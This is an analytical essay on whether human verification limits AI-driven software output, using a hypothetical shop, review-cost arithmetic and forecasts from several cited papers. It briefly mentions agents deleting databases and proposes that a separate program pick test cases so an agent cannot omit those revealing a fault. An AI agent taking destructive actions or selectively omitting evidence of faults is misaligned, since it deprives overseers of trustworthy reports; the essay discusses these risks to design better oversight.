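In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu expect verification to become the main constraint on the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly. Verification takes human time and experience, and sometimes a long wait to see the consequences. They expect a widening "measurability gap" between what agents can do and what people can afford to check.

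Amdahl's law also applies to costs. If a feature costs £400 to code and £100 to check, and each generation of models halves only the coding cost, checking makes up 80% of the total after four generations.

Catalini and colleagues use the two costs to divide work into four zones, shown here with examples from the shop:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
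| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: changing the layout of the refund page | Runaway risk zone: rewriting the entire ordering system overnight |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: negotiating a lower price with the courier | Pure tacit zone: deciding what kind of shop to be in ten years |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm has a reason to use the output without checking it, because the firm keeps the savings while customers and others bear part of any harm. The theory therefore doesn't imply that scarce verification will hold back releases. A firm that skips the checks can release as much as it likes, but the software serves people less well. Counting releases would show no bottleneck at the firms that worry Catalini and colleagues most.

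Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink, as junior jobs disappear and experts record their knowledge in forms that help train their replacements. But if that knowledge can train models, they should learn some of the judgment that verification needs, and the cost of verification should fall, which partly undermines the theory. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two share blind spots. The earlier experiments on AI review support that concern, but they also show that a stronger or better-informed reviewer finds more faults.

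The paper drew attention outside economics, but most responses explain or apply its argument instead of testing it. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, which introduces an interview with Catalini, praises the paper's clarity about the problems of using AI at scale but jokes that it fails to deliver the simplicity its title promises. MIT Sloan concludes that firms should invest in tools to monitor what AI produces and bring people back in when needed. One person with good monitoring can oversee more work, which weakens the idea of a fixed human limit.

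For software, the assumption most open to doubt is that verification will stay labor-intensive. With a machine-checked proof, a reviewer can read a short specification instead of thousands of lines of code. Wu (2026) summarizes the paper's rule in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a talk for a California state senator's town hall: "If it can be measured, it can be industrialized." Some verification can be measured too. A team that plants faults in pull requests can measure how many a reviewer catches, and an AI company could use the same measurements to train a better AI reviewer. The theory is stronger for checks that depend on a distant outcome, such as whether a new refund policy loses customers over two years.

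### Two scenarios for 2031

Chen and Stratton have estimated how much software output depends on the speed of review. According to Woodruff, the November version of their paper simulates the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031, an average of about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4% by 2031, an average of about 35% a year, and is then 2.8 times as high as in the slower scenario.

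The gap arises because coding and review are complements. In the model Chen and Stratton outline in the August version, AI changes both the amount and the quality of code that reaches reviewers. While review stays the same, additional code adds less and less to finished output, but if both steps speed up together, neither holds the other back. The 57.8% is close to the 59% ceiling in Demirer and colleagues' layered model, but the two models use different data and steps, so the match may be a coincidence.

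Both scenarios are simplifications. If "current pace" means that review never gets faster, the lower figure is probably too low, because Meta already merges many changes without human review. The higher figure may be too high, because a real firm would also have to specify, release and find users for 4.4 times as much software.

Even the lower figure, a rise of more than half in output with no improvement in review, would be a considerable change. It challenges the view that coding was never the bottleneck. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, for example, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that making coding instant and perfect would change little from today.

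Woodruff worries about how executives will read the two figures. A firm can speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or it can approve more changes without reading them. Time to approval falls in both cases, and the difference may appear only months later.

### What a stronger model could change in each task

A stronger model could help with specification by generating better questions and working out what each answer would cost. Suppose 2,000 customers a year return part of a discounted order, and the shop could refund each of them either £45 or £40. An agent with access to the order records could show the manager that the more generous rule costs £10,000 a year more, and draft both versions. The manager might then decide in five minutes instead of waiting two weeks for a meeting. But the agent can't discover the shop's view on how generous to be if the shop doesn't have one.

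Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models will take over more decisions. They expect people to move to higher-level ones, because a decision that every competitor can delegate no longer gives anyone an advantage. This is a good reason to think people will still make decisions, but a weaker reason to think those decisions will limit output, since higher-level decisions can be fewer. For example, a manager who sets a yearly refund budget and lets an agent choose the rules makes one decision instead of fifty.

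A stronger model could reduce the need for review by making fewer mistakes. In the earlier example, one in 100 unread payment changes caused a £50,000 fault, so a £60 review that caught half of these faults saved an average of £250. If a better model causes such a fault only once in 1,000 changes, the same review saves an average of £25, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is roughly one fault in 400 changes. Below that rate, the shop could skip these reviews, even if its reviewers read no faster.

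But the shop would need to know that the model was that good. To be 95% confident that these faults are rarer than one in 400, it would have to see about 1,200 payment changes in a row without such a fault. At 100 a month, that would take a year, and a newer model would probably have replaced this one by then. Meta handles enough changes to collect such evidence quickly. A small firm would have to rely on other firms' records, which may not apply to its own code.

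Agents had plenty of room for improvement earlier this year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of sessions recorded by volunteer open-source developers. Only 44% of the agents' code survived into the developers' commits. Commits from "vibe coding", in which the user barely supervises the agent, introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of commits that people wrote alone. The volunteers may not be typical, and stronger models have appeared since. Tighter specifications could also reduce the amount of review needed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that they make agents write less code with fewer defects.

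A stronger model could help with accountability by giving the approver better evidence. Awan found that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer after teams began using agents, and that testing improved slightly, but a long description can still leave out the fault. For a change to refund code, for example, it would be more useful if the agent ran last year's 12,000 refunds through the new code and listed the 14 that came out differently. The approver could judge those 14 without reading any code. A separate program should choose which refunds to run, so that the agent can't leave out those that would reveal a fault.

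### Ability, preference and permission

If a model never made a mistake and everybody knew it, nobody would need to check its code for rounding errors, but the shop would still have to choose its refund policy, because that is a matter of preference. If the model never made a mistake but nobody could be sure of that, the senior engineer would still have to approve every payment change. A better model wouldn't shorten the queue for approval, but a long and trustworthy record of its results might.

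Liability law can slow firms down too, but a company with good evidence from tests could meet its obligations with little human review. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay accountable however good models become. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine but does none of the lifting. In this comparison, accountability and high output coexist, because one operator moves far more than a crowd of people with ropes.

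Their argument is part forecast and part recommendation. To critics who think human control will prove too expensive, they reply that stories of agents deleting databases become news because such carelessness is unusual. But they also call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps in current knowledge. Without that data, we can't tell whether firms are keeping control or most failures just don't become news. Competition could also weaken the norms they rely on because, as Catalini and colleagues argue, a firm that skips the checks keeps the savings.

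### What could limit output next

If models take over most of the checking, a firm will still have to decide what is worth building. Harjot Gill of CodeRabbit told Kerner that review is now "the only gate left" between an idea and the finished product. Without that review, poor ideas would reach the product as long as the software worked as specified.

Faster coding doesn't shorten the time it takes to test ideas on customers. Suppose 3% of visitors to the shop's website buy something, and the shop wants to know whether a new page raises this to 3.3%. At the usual statistical standards, it has to show each version to more than 50,000 visitors. If the site gets 50,000 visitors a week across both versions, the test takes about two weeks. The shop can run several tests at once if they don't interfere with each other, but doing so doesn't bring in more visitors.

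Users' attention is limited too. Total use of new apps stayed roughly flat or fell while their number grew. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless see no sign of a limit on demand for code. They point out that a modern car runs on about 100 million lines, and that people now create small, single-purpose tools that previously weren't worth building. Both can be true, because the code that controls a car's brakes needs none of the driver's attention, while another shopping app competes for attention with every app already on the phone. Attention is therefore more likely to limit consumer software than software that runs in the background.

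The price of computing will matter more if firms replace human review with repeated reviews by agents. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) treats the right mix of people and agents as a cost problem and studies it by simulation. Take the £500 that an unread payment change costs the shop on average, and suppose, as before, that half of it comes from faults the AI reviewer can never see, while each review catches 80% of what remains of the other half:

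| AI review | Expected loss it prevents |
|---|---|
| First | £200 |
| Second | £40 |
| Third | £8 |
| Fourth | £1.60 |
| Fifth | £0.32 |

The shop should stop after four reviews if each costs £1, and after two if each costs £10. Cheaper computing makes more reviews worthwhile, but it doesn't remove the £250 of losses from faults that the reviewer can't see. The shop needs a different kind of check to catch those faults.

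### Signs that would favour each forecast

Forecasts of AI progress often rely on measures of coding alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up engineers at such companies and assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals, so a speed-up of 1.5 times would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. Their August update moved the forecast slightly earlier. But a company that would make this choice might still produce far more with both engineers and AI than with AI alone, so reaching the milestone wouldn't show that people no longer limited output.

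These measures would say more about the bottleneck:

| What to measure | If models are removing the bottleneck | If checking remains scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Human review time per finished change | It falls, and the team still catches as many planted faults | It stays level, or falls while more planted faults slip through |
| Growth in finished work compared with pull requests | The two grow at similar rates | Finished work keeps growing about a third as fast |
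| The months after a stronger model appears | Releases and resolved issues rise sharply | Only commits rise sharply |
| Insurance against software faults | Insurers cover unread code at ordinary prices | Insurers exclude it or require human approval |

If releases rose but use did not, that would suggest the bottleneck had moved to users' attention or to choosing what to build. If the number of pull requests stopped growing while firms cut back on agents to save money, the cause would more likely be the price of computing than review.

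A firm can also test whether its own limit is the agents' ability or people's trust in them. It could let agents approve all its low-risk changes and have people read a random half of them without delaying the release. If the readers found almost nothing over several hundred changes, the remaining reasons for requiring human approval of such changes would be rules or caution, and managers could decide whether to relax them. If the readers found serious faults, the firm would know that human approval had been protecting its customers.

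Public data can show how quickly delegation spreads. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) tracks 214.1 million commits and pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, and who reviews the work. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the total, but the index counts commits for some agents and pull requests for others, so following one agent over time is safer than comparing several. If AI did a growing share of the reviews, that would support Martin's prediction about what developers will do, but it wouldn't show that the reviews were good enough.

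Early figures may not show which scenario is happening. Growth in Chen and Stratton's slower scenario has to slow as output approaches its plateau, so both scenarios could look much the same for the first year or two. A firm whose output rose by 20% next year couldn't tell from that figure alone which scenario it was in.
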